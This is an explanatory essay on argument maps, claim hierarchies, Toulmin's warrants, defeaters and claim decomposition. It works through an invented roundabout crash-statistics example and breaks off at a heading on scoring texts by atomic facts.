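# Argument maps and claim hierarchies as tools for reviewing the evidence behind a claim

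## What an argument map shows and where the practice came from

An argument map is a diagram of the reasoning for and against a conclusion. Each box holds one statement, and the lines between boxes show which statements support or oppose which. Many maps are claim hierarchies, which are trees with one conclusion at the top and layers of supporting statements beneath it. Lawyers have drawn such diagrams to sort the evidence in a trial, and philosophers use them to teach critical thinking. Engineers write a related document, the assurance case, to argue that a system has a required property such as safety.

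People draw arguments as maps because prose puts reasons in a sequence, and that sequence doesn't show which reason supports which claim. The third sentence of a paragraph may support the first, the fourth may answer an objection to the second, and a "therefore" may refer to the previous line or to the previous page. The reader has to work out these connections before judging any of the argument. Davies, Barnett and van Gelder, in *Using Computer-Aided Argument Mapping to Teach Reasoning*, add that dense prose can seem rigorous even when the reasoning is loose, whereas the faults of a badly made map are plain. They teach with maps and so are advocates for them, but most people who have reviewed a long report will recognise the difficulty.

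### An invented example

Suppose that a town council replaces a crossroads with a roundabout and later announces that the roundabout reduced injury crashes. The town and its figures are fictitious. As an indented list, the council's argument looks like this:

- Top claim: The roundabout reduced injury crashes at the junction.
  - S1: Recorded injury crashes fell from 24 in the three years before the roundabout opened to 12 in the three years after.
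    - Evidence: police crash records
  - S2: Recording practice did not change.
    - Evidence: the police reporting rules for those six years
  - S3: Traffic through the junction did not fall.
    - Evidence: vehicle counts
  - S4: The fall is larger than chance and regression to the mean would produce.
    - Evidence: a statistical comparison with similar junctions

S4 concerns regression to the mean, the tendency for more ordinary results to follow extreme ones. Crash numbers at a single junction vary by chance, and councils tend to rebuild a junction after a run of bad years. Crashes would usually fall after such a run even without the rebuilding.

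The top claim and S1 to S4 are all claims, statements that someone puts forward as true and that others can challenge or support. S1 to S4 are sub-claims because the council offers them in support of a claim above them. They are also leaf claims because the council does not break them down further and each rests directly on evidence. The move from the four sub-claims to the top claim is a step, as is the move from the crash records to S1.

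Davies and colleagues say a claim should be a complete sentence, make a single point, be precise enough to be true or false, and contain no reasoning. "Recording practice did not change, so the fall is real" breaks the last rule because it contains two claims and an inference from one to the other. A reader who accepts the first claim but doubts the second cannot attach an objection to the second alone.

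S1 to S4 give linked support, meaning that they work only together. To test for this, Jacquette (2011), in *Enhancing the Diagramming Method in Informal Logic*, removes one premise and asks whether the conclusion would still hold. Without S2, some crashes might have gone unrecorded, and without S3, the roads might have been emptier. The test is complicated because the dependence need not run both ways. In an example from Davies and colleagues, "a trip to Rome would let us visit your relatives" is some reason to go to Rome, while "we really need to visit your relatives" is no reason to go there until the other statement joins it. Similarly, the halving of crashes in S1 is some reason to credit the roundabout, but the steady traffic in S3 is no reason on its own to believe anything about crashes. Jacquette works with deductive arguments, in which the premises either suffice or do not. Here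 support comes in degrees, so the result of the test depends on how much support one counts as enough.

In the other arrangement, convergent support, each reason gives some support alone. Suppose the council also measured speeds and found that drivers now cross the junction more slowly. That would support the top claim even if the crash records were worthless, so it belongs on a separate branch. It needs its own linked premise, that slower collisions injure fewer people. Davies and colleagues hold that every argument has at least two linked premises, though writers often leave one out. A weak convergent reason does not weaken a strong one. Davies and colleagues say students often miss this and decide against the side of a debate that makes more blunders, even though that side may also have the one conclusive reason.

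Support is serial when the conclusion of one step serves as a premise in the next. If a resident questions S3, the council can add a claim beneath it, for example, that traffic counters on all four approach roads counted as many vehicles after the opening as before. S3 is then no longer a leaf claim, and a chain runs from the counter data through S3 to the top claim. How far down to go is a matter of judgement. In another example from Davies and colleagues, a housemate's word is enough to establish that there is no milk in the fridge. But the stopping point is always provisional, and a suspicious reader can ask for another layer.

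An objection is a claim, or a group of claims working together, that counts against another claim or against a step. For example, someone might object to S2 that the police stopped attending crashes with only slight injuries in the year the roundabout opened. If that is true, S2 fails, and so does the whole argument from crash records, because its four parts are linked. The argument from speeds is unaffected. A reader can trace this on the map in a few seconds, but would have to work it out from the council's report.

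### Diagrams that look similar

Several other kinds of diagram also consist of words joined by lines. A mind map of the same subject might have "roundabout" in the middle and "crashes", "cost" and "noise" around it, and the lines would mean only that one idea brings another to mind. In a concept map, the lines carry labels for relations of any kind, such as "roundabout – slows – vehicles". A decision tree sets out choices and what may follow from each, so it would help a council choose between a roundabout and traffic lights. None of these needs to contain a reason for believing anything. In *Earliest argument map*, van Gelder (2009) requires an argument map's nodes to be whole propositions and its links to be relations of inference or evidence between them. That also excludes Venn diagrams, which logicians have long used for other purposes.

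### From Whately's tree to mapping software

Argument mapping appeared late for such a simple idea, and van Gelder (2007) found it odd that it had only begun to take off in the preceding decade. The earliest example known to specialists is in *Elements of Logic*, a textbook by Richard Whately, later Archbishop of Dublin, first published in 1826. Whately tells students to start from an argument's final conclusion, find the grounds on which it rests, and then treat each ground as a conclusion in turn, until they reach assertions that need no proof. In a footnote, he recommends drawing the result "in the form of a Tree, or Logical Division". His tree has letters in place of real statements ("Z is X", proved by "Y is X" and "Z is Y"), so van Gelder classes it as a template for a map rather than a map of an actual argument.

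The date is also somewhat uncertain. In the fourth edition (1831), Whately credits the directions to the preface of an abridgement by Samuel Hinds. The abridgement was presumably written after the book it shortens, so the tree may have been added to *Elements of Logic* after 1826. Van Gelder thinks it implausible that nobody drew one earlier, but he had watched for an example for years without finding one.

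In 1913, John Henry Wigmore, an American scholar of the law of evidence, set out to determine rationally the "net persuasive effect of a mixed mass of evidence" in trials (quoted in Leclerc, Verges and Vial, 2022). *Wigmore's Chart Method* (Goodwin, 2000) describes the chart he devised. Squares stand for testimony and circles for most other facts, and numbers refer to a separate list of statements. Evidence goes below what it supports. Objections that would explain a fact away go to the left of it, and replies to those objections go to the right.

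One of Wigmore's charts concerns a man named Umilian, whom prosecutors accused of murdering a man named Jedrusik. The proposed motive was a grudge over a letter in which Jedrusik, trying to prevent Umilian's wedding, falsely told a priest that Umilian already had a family in the old country. The left side of the chart gives the objection that the wedding took place anyway, so the grudge would have faded. The right side gives the reply that the two men remained in daily contact, so the grudge must have lasted. Wigmore thus added a fixed place for the other side's case. Such charts could be very large. Goodwin received one with 613 numbered propositions and cites another that was 37 feet long. Lawyers and logicians largely ignored the method for decades.

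Monroe Beardsley reinvented the tree diagram, apparently without knowing of Wigmore. His *Practical Logic* (1950) used a simpler notation of circled numbers and arrows. It distinguished convergent and serial arguments from divergent ones, in which one reason supports several conclusions, and used the diagrams to expose circular arguments. James Freeman later refined this approach, and *Using Argument Diagramming to Teach Critical Thinking in a First-Year Writing Course* (Harrell and Wetzel, 2015) calls the result the Beardsley-Freeman model. English and rhetoric departments in the United States mostly adopted the model that Stephen Toulmin published in 1958 instead.

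In 1973 Stephen Thomas introduced the term "linked" for premises that depend on each other. This also gave him a way to diagram unstated premises, since a missing premise normally works together with a stated one. Others had already distinguished dependent from independent premises, but Thomas popularised the distinction, though *Using Argument Types* (2002) suggests that people may discuss linked, convergent, serial and divergent arguments as types more often than they use these types in analysis. In 1976 Michael Scriven labelled unstated premises with letters, to distinguish them from the numbered ones, and added counterarguments to the diagram. Reed, Walton and Macagno reproduce drawings from most of these authors in *Argument diagramming in logic, law and artificial intelligence*, and the drawings closely resemble one another.

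Meanwhile Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel, who worked on planning and design, had started from a question instead of a conclusion, which suits people who have not yet made up their minds. In their issue-based information systems, which date from the 1970s, a group writes down an issue, then the rival positions on it, then the arguments for and against each.

Robert Horn's 1998 maps cover the entire academic controversy over whether computers can think. Yoshimi, who worked on the maps from 1992 to 1997, reports in *Mapping the Structure of Debate* (2004) that the team read more than 400 articles and books and extracted 801 arguments by over 380 authors. Each box summarizes a whole argument, and each line shows that one argument supports or disputes another. Yoshimi counts a new argument as disputing an old one only if its conclusion contradicts some statement in the old argument, it is relevant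 to that argument, and its author means it as a challenge. At this scale, the council's entire case would be one box, and a reader who wanted S1 to S4 would need a second map inside it.

Tim van Gelder's programs, Reason!Able and later Rationale and bCisive, made argument maps easier to revise and read. Whately's students had to write out every premise again whenever they revised a tree, and readers of Beardsley's diagrams had to look up each number in a key. In the software, each box contains the full sentence, and the user can drag it elsewhere. Rationale colours reasons green, objections red and replies to objections orange. It does not check the reasoning, and a user can fill its boxes with fragments or questions.

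### From a paragraph to a map

Beardsley's instructions for mapping a text still work with pencil and paper. They are to bracket and number the statements, circle the words that signal reasoning, supply any such words that the author left out, and draw the arrows. Suppose the council's press release reads:

> Injury crashes at the junction fell from 24 to 12 after the roundabout opened. Police recorded crashes in the same way throughout and traffic was no lighter, so the junction really is safer. Clearly the roundabout worked.

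These three sentences contain five statements: (1) crashes fell from 24 to 12, (2) police recorded them in the same way, (3) traffic was no lighter, (4) the junction is safer, and (5) the roundabout worked. The mapper should circle "so" and check how it is used, because it often introduces an explanation instead of a conclusion. Here it marks a conclusion. "Clearly" is filler. A "therefore" is missing before (5), the passage's main conclusion. Statement (5) is also too vague to check, and the mapper should rewrite it as "the roundabout reduced injury crashes".

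The press release contains nothing about chance or regression to the mean. The argument needs S4 all the same, since a lucky three years would not make a junction safer, so the mapper adds it as [a], with brackets to show that the council did not write it. In the notation that Jacquette describes, plus signs join linked premises:

```
(1) + (2) + (3) + [a]
          ↓
         (4)
          ↓
         (5)
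```

This map has a layer that the indented list lacked. The argument in the press release goes first to the claim that the junction is safer and then to the claim that the roundabout is the cause, while the list goes straight to the top claim. Someone analysing another person's text should keep the extra layer, because it is in the text. There is more freedom when building a case, which Goodwin points out is the main use Wigmore intended for the charts.

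The diagram does not show whether the reason behind either arrow supports the conclusion. Jacquette shows that quite different arguments can have the same diagram. "If it is raining, the rooftops are wet; it is raining; so the rooftops are wet" has the same shape as an argument about who is taller than whom, and an argument that merely repeats its premise can look just like one that does not. Reed and colleagues observe that Beardsley's arrows represent the step from reason to conclusion without justifying it.

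Davies and colleagues teach a check, named the Rabbit Rule after the conjuror's hat, that catches some of what the arrows leave out. Under this rule, no important term may appear in a conclusion unless it is already in the premises. The step from (4) to (5) fails the check because the roundabout is a cause in (5) but is absent from (4), and in (1) it only fixes a date. The argument needs a further statement to connect a fall after the roundabout with a fall caused by it, and the press release does not contain one.

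## The warrant: what licenses a step from evidence to claim

The connecting statement missing from the council's press release is a warrant, a general rule that permits the step from a certain kind of evidence to a certain kind of claim. The British philosopher Stephen Toulmin used the term in *The Uses of Argument* (1958), which he wrote to attack the assumption that every significant argument can take the form of a logical proof. He took the law courts as his model because lawyers already separate the facts of a case from the rules that make those facts matter. Hitchcock and Verheij (2006), in their introduction to a book of essays on the model, report that Toulmin's fellow philosophers were hostile at first, while specialists in law, psychology and speech communication took up his ideas.

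### Six parts and the questions behind them

Toulmin builds the model from an imagined conversation in which a challenger keeps questioning a speaker's assertion. The assertion, or claim, is that Harry is a British subject. When the challenger asks, "What have you got to go on?", the speaker replies that Harry was born in Bermuda. Toulmin calls such facts data. If the challenger doubts where Harry was born, the speaker has to settle that first, in a separate argument.

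Someone who accepts that Harry was born in Bermuda can still ask how that shows he is a British subject. The speaker has to answer with a rule, called the warrant, that a man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject. The rule applies equally to anyone else born there. More facts about Harry would not help, because the same question would arise about each of them.

If the challenger then doubts the rule, the speaker answers with its backing, the statutes on the nationality of people born in British colonies. Since the rule has exceptions, the claim also needs a qualifier, "presumably", and the exceptions go into the argument as conditions of rebuttal, such as both of Harry's parents being aliens or Harry having since become American. ICAR's *Layout of Argument (Toulmin)*, an entry from a French research laboratory, stresses that the qualifier does more than soften the claim. "Presumably"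 stands for those particular exceptions, and a speaker who can't name any has no reason to use it.

Toulmin distinguishes a datum from the denial of an exception. *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence* (Verheij, 2009) quotes a passage in which Harry's birth in Bermuda establishes by itself a presumption that he is British. The fact that his parents were not aliens is also relevant, but only because it removes one way the presumption might fail, and nobody would conclude from that fact alone that he was British.

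### The council's step in the same form

The step from S1 to the claim about the roundabout has the same six parts, though the council stated only two of them.

| Part | What the challenger wants to know | Harry | The roundabout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | What are you asserting? | Harry is a British subject | The roundabout reduced injury crashes |
| Data | What have you got to go on? | Harry was born in Bermuda | Recorded injury crashes fell from 24 to 12 (S1) |
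| Warrant | How do you get there? | A man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject | If recorded injury crashes halve after a junction gets a new layout, one may take it that the layout reduced them |
| Backing | Why trust that rule? | The nationality statutes | Studies of other junctions that councils rebuilt |
| Qualifier | How firmly do you hold the claim? | Presumably | Presumably |
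| Rebuttal | When would the rule not apply? | Both parents were aliens, or Harry became an American | Recording changed, traffic fell, chance or regression to the mean explains the fall, or something else made the junction safer |

In the council's list, S2, S3 and S4 are premises linked to S1, but here each rules out a condition of rebuttal. This explains why the dependence between them and S1 ran only one way. The halving of crashes creates a presumption in favour of the roundabout, and steady traffic removes a reason to doubt that presumption.

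The list shows S2, S3 and S4 separately, with evidence under each, so a reviewer can check them one at a time. The Toulmin layout makes it easier to notice an unaddressed exception. For example, if the council also lowered the speed limit on the approach roads in the month the roundabout opened, all four sub-claims could be true and the lower limit might still explain the whole fall.

Writing out the warrant also shows that it does not account for regression to the mean, so it needs backing from studies that do.

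### Why Toulmin does not call the warrant a premise

In a traditional syllogism, Harry's birthplace would be the minor premise and the rule about Bermudans the major premise. Toulmin asks whether the two are similar enough to both be called premises. The grammar of a sentence does not settle how it is being used. A speaker might say "all A are B" to report what people have observed ("whenever A, one has found that B") or to permit an inference ("whenever A, one may take it that B").

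In Toulmin's example, Anne has red hair because she is Jack's sister and all of Jack's sisters have red hair. Verheij sets out two readings of the general statement about the sisters. It can mean that somebody has checked every sister's hair and found it red, in which case it is backing and already includes the fact about Anne. It can also mean that one may assume any sister of Jack's has red hair, which makes it a warrant.

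Toulmin calls an argument analytic if the backing for its warrant includes the information in the conclusion, and substantial otherwise. The first version of the Anne argument is analytic only while the speaker can see all the sisters, when it would make more sense to look at Anne's hair than to argue about it. A year after the check, she may have dyed her hair or gone white, so the conclusion needs "presumably" and the argument has become substantial. Toulmin doubts that any practical argument is analytic, because people argue from things they are more sure of to things they are less sure of. The council's argument is substantial because studies of other junctions do not include what happened at this one.

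The distinction between warrant and backing limits what formal validity can show. On Toulmin's account, an argument is formally valid if one can reach the conclusion by rearranging the parts of the premises. Any argument passes this test if its warrant is suitably worded, but most fail when the backing replaces the warrant. For example, "Harry was born in Bermuda; Parliament passed certain statutes; so Harry is a British subject" leaves the reader to work out what the statutes imply. A valid form may therefore show only that someone chose the warrant to fit, so a reviewer still has to check whether the backing supports it. *Toulmin's Analytic Arguments* (2010) objects that the line between analytic and substantial arguments is unclear and that the model does not depend on it. The second objection seems right, because a reader can distinguish the crash figures from the rule for interpreting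 them without deciding whether any argument is analytic.

Toulmin's other reason for keeping warrants apart is that similar-looking rules need different backing. Verheij gives three of Toulmin's examples: a whale will be a mammal, a Bermudan will be a Briton, and a Saudi Arabian will be a Muslim. The rule about whales rests on a system of classification, the rule about Bermudans on law, and the rule about Saudis on statistics. A reviewer would check the rule about Saudis by asking who collected the figures and when, but those questions wouldn't help check the rule about whales.

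Toulmin also distinguishes using a warrant from establishing one, and he borrows the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's comparison with travelling on a railway and building it. The council is using a rule that researchers established by comparing earlier junctions. A reviewer who doubts the rule has to examine their work, since more data from this junction would not establish the rule.

### Achilles and the Tortoise

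Lewis Carroll had already given an independent reason for thinking that a rule of inference cannot be just one more premise. In Carroll's *What the Tortoise said to Achilles* (1895), Achilles offers the Tortoise a short piece of geometry:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) The two sides are equal to each other.

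The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z. Achilles says that Z must be true if A and B are, and the Tortoise has him write this down as a further premise, C. The Tortoise then accepts C but still doesn't accept Z, because nobody has yet stated that Z must be true if A, B and C are. Achilles writes that down as D, and then needs E for the same reason. Some months later, the Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps and expects several million more.

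Each time Achilles turns the rule into a premise, the longer argument contains a new step that needs its own rule. At some point a reasoner has to draw the conclusion, and no added premise can replace that step. Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, note that nobody published a reply in Carroll's lifetime, though philosophers of logic now treat the dialogue as a classic.

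The regress shows only that every argument uses at least one rule that is not among its premises, which is less than Toulmin needs. That rule might be purely logical, such as "from P, and if P then Q, infer Q", and the statement about halved crashes could then be an ordinary premise. Treating that statement as a warrant requires Toulmin's other considerations, about exceptions and backing.

### Two ways to defeat a step

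Toulmin's conditions of rebuttal mix two things that the epistemologist John Pollock later separated. Both men worked with defeasible reasoning, in which a good reason can lose its force when new information arrives. Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* traces the term "defeasible" to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who introduced it in 1948.

Suppose that P is a defeasible reason to believe Q. A rebutting defeater, as Pollock defines it in *Justification and Defeat*, is a reason to deny Q. An undercutting defeater breaks the connection between P and Q but leaves open whether Q is true. In Pollock's example, an object looks red, which is a reason to believe that it is red. The observer then learns that red lights are shining on it, and that such lights can make things look red when they aren't. The observer should no longer infer that the object is red, but the lights are no reason to think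 it has some other colour, since red things look red under red light too.

On a map, a rebutting defeater attaches to the box that contains the claim, and an undercutting defeater attaches to the line that leads there:

```
S1: recorded crashes             The roundabout reduced
fell from 24 to 12   --------->  injury crashes
                         ^                 ^
                         |                 |
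               UNDERCUTTING:        REBUTTING:
               the speed limit      cameras recorded more
               fell in the          near-collisions after
               same month           the opening than before
```

The two call for different responses. If drivers now come close to colliding more often, a reviewer has evidence on both sides and must weigh it. If the speed limit fell, there is nothing to weigh. The crash records have lost much of their force as evidence about the roundabout, and the reviewer needs some way to tell its effect from the effect of the lower limit. (Logicians have since worked out ways to compute which arguments survive when many of them attack one another.)

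Toulmin's term "rebuttal" is therefore broader than Pollock's. Harry's becoming an American is a reason to think he is no longer British, so it is a rebuttal in Pollock's sense too. His having alien parents is closer to an undercutter, because it means the rule doesn't apply to him but leaves open whether he became British in some other way.

Whether an objection undercuts or rebuts can also depend on how much the author has written down. If the map has only S1 and the top claim, the earlier objection that the police stopped attending crashes with slight injuries undercuts the step between them. On the council's fuller map, the same objection rebuts S2, the claim that recording practice did not change. With S2 on the map, the objection applies to a box instead of a line, and evidence can be placed beneath that box.

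### Whether people can tell data from warrants

Data and warrants are harder to tell apart than the example of Harry suggests. In *Warranting Arguments, the Virtue of Verb*, Klumpp (2005) reports from long experience of teaching argumentation that the question of whether a statement is data or a warrant "is still guaranteed to glaze eyes". Klumpp partly blames Toulmin for defining the warrant in at least seven ways in one chapter. Some of the definitions are based on the form of the sentence, such as "if D, then C", and others on what the statement does in the argument.

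The remedy is to treat "warrant" as a verb and ask how these data warrant that claim. In one of Klumpp's examples, Bonnie tells Jeremy that he cannot graduate in May because he missed the deadline for a form. Jeremy replies that he thought such deadlines were lenient. Bonnie answers that most are, but long experience shows that this one is not. Jeremy has questioned the step from the missed deadline to the claim, and Bonnie has defended it, without either having to sort sentences into types. Klumpp admits to having no systematic data on whether students do better with this approach.

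Frans van Eemeren, Rob Grootendorst and Tjark Kruiger went further in 1984, writing that data and warrants are impossible to tell apart in practice. Hitchcock (2002), in *Toulmin's Warrants*, tested this on 50 arguments drawn at random from several hundred thousand English-language books in a university library. In 49, he had no difficulty finding a general rule that would license the step and distinguishing it from the stated grounds. The exception came from a religious dialogue of 1709, in which one speaker supports a charge against the other with a definition of superstition.

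That result is good evidence against "impossible", but it is one specialist's work on his own theory. Other researchers have measured whether two readers would choose the same rule, which is a separate question. Hitchcock's result is also compatible with what Klumpp saw, because Hitchcock's task may be easier. The students were sorting sentences already on the page, while Hitchcock counted anything offered in support as grounds, unless the text signalled otherwise, and then formulated a rule that the author had usually left out.

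James Freeman raised a more awkward case, in which someone says that John will miss a party because he won't go if Mary does. The stated reason looks like a rule, and the unstated one, that Mary is coming, looks like a fact. Hitchcock replies that the stated reason is the datum, because it is all the speaker offers in support. The unstated part can still serve as a general rule, since "Mary is coming" is logically equivalent to "whatever is true if Mary is coming is true". The equivalence holds, but if any particular fact can be restated as a rule, readers can no longer recognise a warrant by its generality, only by its function in the argument.

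### Fields and the charge of relativism

Toulmin held that the standards for judging an argument depend on its field. This has caused more trouble than any other part of the book, because it isn't clear what a field is. He defined arguments as belonging to the same field when their data and conclusions are of the same logical type. Bermejo-Luque (2004), in *Toulmin's Model of Argument and the Question of Relativism*, finds this definition of little help, because Toulmin's examples of logical types include Euclid's *Elements* and statistical reports about Swedes. Later writers have identified fields with subject matters, audiences, academic disciplines, ways of talking and problem-solving practices.

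Toulmin wrote that validity is "an intra-field, not an inter-field notion". Godden (2009), in *The Epistemic Utility of Toulmin's Argument Fields*, objects that if this is so, one field may accept an argument that another rejects, and any standard for choosing between them will belong to some field too. An astrologer's prediction would be a good argument in astrology, and nobody could say that it was simply a bad one. The communication scholar Charles Willard accepted something close to this conclusion and described a field's standards as conventions with no further justification.

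Bermejo-Luque answers that fields supply facts but do not change the standards of argument. A physician can judge more easily than a layperson whether a certain mutation leads to a certain disease, but the layperson lacks only information, which they could get the same way the physician did. Likewise, a traffic engineer who reviews the council's case knows more about junctions than a resident does, but the same standards for a good reason apply to both.

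Godden is not persuaded, mainly because Bermejo-Luque's defence also holds that a word like "impossible" has the same force in every field, which is to rule something out, and that only the criteria for using it vary. He objects that theoretical physicists may well consider something that engineers rule out as technically impossible, so the force varies too. He would drop fields and keep warrants, judging each warrant by how reliably it leads from true data to true claims. People could still demand more reliability for some purposes than for others. For example, a gemologist may demand a more precise analysis of a stone than a geologist would.

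Freeman (2005), in *Systematizing Toulmin's Warrants*, classifies warrants by how people come to recognise the connection between evidence and claim, instead of by field. They may recognise it a priori, empirically, through institutions such as the law, or through value judgements. The rule about Bermudans is institutional, and the rule about crashes is empirical. This classification preserves Toulmin's point that different warrants need different backing, without letting a community set its own standards. Hitchcock gives up the strong thesis because many warrants belong to no field. For example, a jealous husband who sees his wife walking to the bus stop with a colleague and concludes that they are having an affair is relying on a rule about human behaviour that a non-specialist can see is false.

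Hitchcock and Verheij remark that such defenders may be trying to save Toulmin from his own views, since a late address of his suggests that he did not want this. For reviewing evidence, Godden's test of reliability looks like the best of these proposals, provided that the rule is stated with the circumstances in which people use it. Pinto (2006), in *Evaluating Inferences*, ties a warrant's reliability to the typical circumstances of its use. The council's rule might be fairly reliable for junctions that engineers picked at random but unreliable for those they picked after a run of crashes, whether or not a field approved the rule.

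### Supplying a missing premise instead

A sceptic can accept all this and still ask why warrants need their own category. The mapper of the press release filled a gap by adding [a], using only premises and conclusions, and could add the rule about halved crashes in the same way. Freeman (2011), in *Toulmin's Problematic Notion of Warrant*, argues that when a writer states a general rule to convince someone, the natural reading is that the reader should reason from it, as from any other premise. Rules that nobody states are not part of the argument, and a mapper should not have to write one beside every deductive step just to complete a diagram.

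Hitchcock largely agrees about the diagrams. He thinks finding the warrant is part of evaluating an argument, which comes after the mapper has recorded what the text contains. But he denies that an unstated warrant is a missing premise. The weakest premise that would make the council's argument formally valid is that either S1 is false or the top claim is true. That premise gives no reason to believe anything about roundabouts, and people who accept the argument are assuming something more general.

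There may also be more than one way to fill in a missing premise. Hitchcock's example is the argument that marijuana should be legal because it is no more dangerous than alcohol, which is legal. The unstated rule might apply to anything no more dangerous than alcohol, to anything no more dangerous than something legal, or only to marijuana. A reviewer can't tell from the text which rule the author had in mind, but can ask instead whether any of them is justified.

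Bermejo-Luque defines the warrant more narrowly than either of them, as the particular conditional "if Harry was born in Bermuda, then Harry is a British subject". She treats general rules as reasons for believing that conditional. Drawing on Carroll's regress, she argues that if every step needed a justified rule, the move from the rule to the step would need another, and nobody would ever be entitled to conclude anything. So the conditional only has to be true or highly plausible, and it needs justifying only when someone challenges it. This fits how reviewers work, since they want backing only for the doubtful lines on a map.

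The missing-premise method does as well as Toulmin's when the mapper has foreseen the doubt, as with S2 and [a], but worse when nobody foresaw it. A reviewer who knows about the speed limit may accept S1, S2, S3 and S4, with all the evidence under them, and still not accept that the roundabout reduced crashes. This reviewer has no box to dispute, because the four sub-claims are true as far as anyone knows and the top claim may be true too. The council could add a fifth premise, that nothing else made the junction safer, but only after someone has pointed out that the step fails without it.

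A map for reviewers therefore has to let them object to a line. It doesn't need to show a warrant on every line from the start, which avoids the clutter Freeman complained about. When a reviewer objects, the author can state the rule and its backing, and the reviewer can then say more exactly what is wrong. Pineau (2013) uses Toulmin's layout to sort familiar fallacies in this way. In a fallacy of irrelevance, none of the rules that might license the step has any backing. In a hasty conclusion, the rule is weak, or it supports only "possibly" where the author has written "certainly". The council's conclusion is hasty because the speed limit was also lowered. The council could repair it by claiming only that the roundabout and the lower limit together presumably reduced injury crashes.

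## Decomposition: breaking a claim into sub-claims

Decomposition replaces a claim with several narrower claims that together should establish it. The council decomposed its top claim when it listed S1 to S4 beneath it. Someone who can't judge whether a roundabout reduced crashes may still be able to judge whether the police changed their reporting rules. But the answers about S1 to S4 count for or against the top claim only as far as the split was sound, and checking the sub-claims may not reveal a bad split, however thorough the checking is.

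### The equivalence rule

In the ideal decomposition, the parent claim P is equivalent to the conjunction of its sub-claims:

P ⇔ C₁ ∧ C₂ ∧ … ∧ Cₙ

When a claim is split into sub-claims that are each necessary and jointly sufficient, it is false if any of them is false and true if all of them are true. For example, "Injury crashes fell on all four approach roads" splits into one claim for each road. A reviewer who finds that crashes rose on one road has refuted the parent claim, and one who confirms the fall on all four has confirmed it.

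Many decompositions meet only one of the conditions, or neither.

| Sub-claims are | If all are true | If one is false | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary and sufficient | P is true | P is false | "Crashes fell on all four roads", split into one claim for each road |
| Only sufficient | P is true | P may still be true | "Crashes fell on at least one road", supported by claims about the northern and southern roads |
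| Only necessary | P may still be false | P is false | "Crashes fell on all four roads", split into claims about the three busiest |
| Only evidence | P is more probable | P loses support but may be true | The council's top claim, supported by S1 to S4 |

The council's sub-claims are not necessary for the top claim. If traffic had doubled, recorded crashes might have risen even though the roundabout prevented many. S1 would then be false, but the top claim would still be true. Refuting S1 therefore defeats the council's argument without showing that the roundabout failed. The sub-claims are not sufficient either, because of the speed limit.

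Equivalence between a claim and its sub-claims concerns whether they are true, but reviewers usually have only degrees of support. Four sub-claims that are each probably true can form a conjunction that is probably false, because the doubts accumulate. A useful split also needs sub-claims that are easier to check than the parent claim. Equivalence alone isn't enough, because an author could achieve it by copying the parent into the box below.

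### Four ways to split a claim

Engineers who write safety arguments have named some of the usual moves. In a report for the British defence laboratory Dstl on autonomous systems, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) use a small set of standard steps that earlier work had identified in real safety cases. They use "decomposition" only for dividing some aspect of a claim into parts, and have separate names for two of the moves below.

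One way to break up a claim is by component. "The junction is safe for its users" becomes separate claims about drivers, cyclists and pedestrians.

Another way to split a claim is by hazard or by rival explanation. A safety engineer lists the hazards and claims that the design controls each one. Similarly, S2, S3 and S4 each rule out a rival explanation of the fall in crashes.

An author can also make a vague term concrete, which Bloomfield and colleagues call concretion. For example, the press release's claim that "the roundabout worked" became "the roundabout reduced injury crashes". This makes the claim checkable but narrows it, and a resident who wanted shorter queues may feel the council has answered a different question.

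The last way is to substitute a related claim. Nobody has a list of every crash that happened, so S1 is about recorded crashes, and S2 has to connect the records with the actual crashes. Bloomfield and colleagues, for example, replace the claim that a system has some property with the claim that it meets a set of requirements. Whoever makes the argument must then show that the requirements are well-defined, complete and valid, because otherwise the system could meet all of them and still lack the property.

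Each of these moves needs a justification, which Bloomfield and colleagues put in a "side claim". A side claim is close to Toulmin's warrant but has its own box on the diagram. They admit that they often omit side claims for conciseness, and say that a real case would have to state and justify them. The side claim for a component split can be easy to check, as when a street plan shows that exactly four roads meet at the junction. For a split by rival explanation, the side claim is that there are no other explanations, which is harder to check because no document lists all the possible ones.

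### The sub-claim that nobody wrote

Suppose the council gives S1 to S4 to four reviewers, one each. They confirm the crash records, the reporting rules, the vehicle counts and the statistics, respectively. All four sub-claims pass, but none of them covers the lower speed limit.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the junction would have had 20 injury crashes in the later three years if nothing had changed, because the earlier 24 were partly bad luck. Suppose also that the lower speed limit would have cut the 20 to 12 with or without the roundabout. Then S1 to S4 would all be true, even though the roundabout prevented no crashes. The reviewers would have judged their individual sub-claims correctly, but none of them would have checked the inference from those sub-claims to the main claim, which is where the error lies.

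To find the gap, someone has to assume that every sub-claim is true and then try to describe a situation in which the top claim is false. Bloomfield and colleagues similarly suggest a counter-case that aims to refute the claim, and their examples of sources of doubt include a case that omits certain hazards. This requires knowing the subject. A statistician in another city might never think of the speed limit, which would be obvious to a resident who drives through the junction.

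The fifth premise, that nothing else made the junction safer, would do much to make the set sufficient. But it is nearly as hard to check as the top claim, because the reviewer must think of everything else that might have changed. A narrower premise, "The lower speed limit does not explain the fall", is much easier to check, since the council could look at junctions where the limit fell and the layout stayed the same. However, it does not rule out other causes, such as new street lighting or a nearby road closure. It seems best to include both premises, with evidence under the narrower one and a note under the general one that it rests on judgement, so that the reader can see where doubt remains.

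### When the parts interact

A decomposition can also list every part and still fail, because a whole may lack a property that each of its parts has. Assuming otherwise is the fallacy of composition. The inference is harmless for quantities that add up, so if crashes fell on each of the four roads, the total fell. But safety does not add up in this way. A roundabout and a pedestrian crossing may each be safe, but if the crossing is just beyond one of the roundabout's exits, cars that stop for pedestrians will queue back into the circulating traffic.

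Interaction also limits what the council can say about its two changes. Suppose now that there would have been 20 crashes in the later three years with neither change, 18 with only the roundabout, 18 with only the lower limit, and 12 with both. Each change alone prevents two crashes, but together they prevent eight. The claim "The two changes prevented eight crashes" therefore doesn't split into separate claims about the roundabout and the limit, because four of the eight depend on the combination.

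The remedy is to add a claim about how the parts work together. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a safety monitor for an autonomous vehicle that has three guards, one each for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. Besides the claims about each guard, their argument includes a side claim to justify how the guards are combined.

### Scoring a text by its atomic facts

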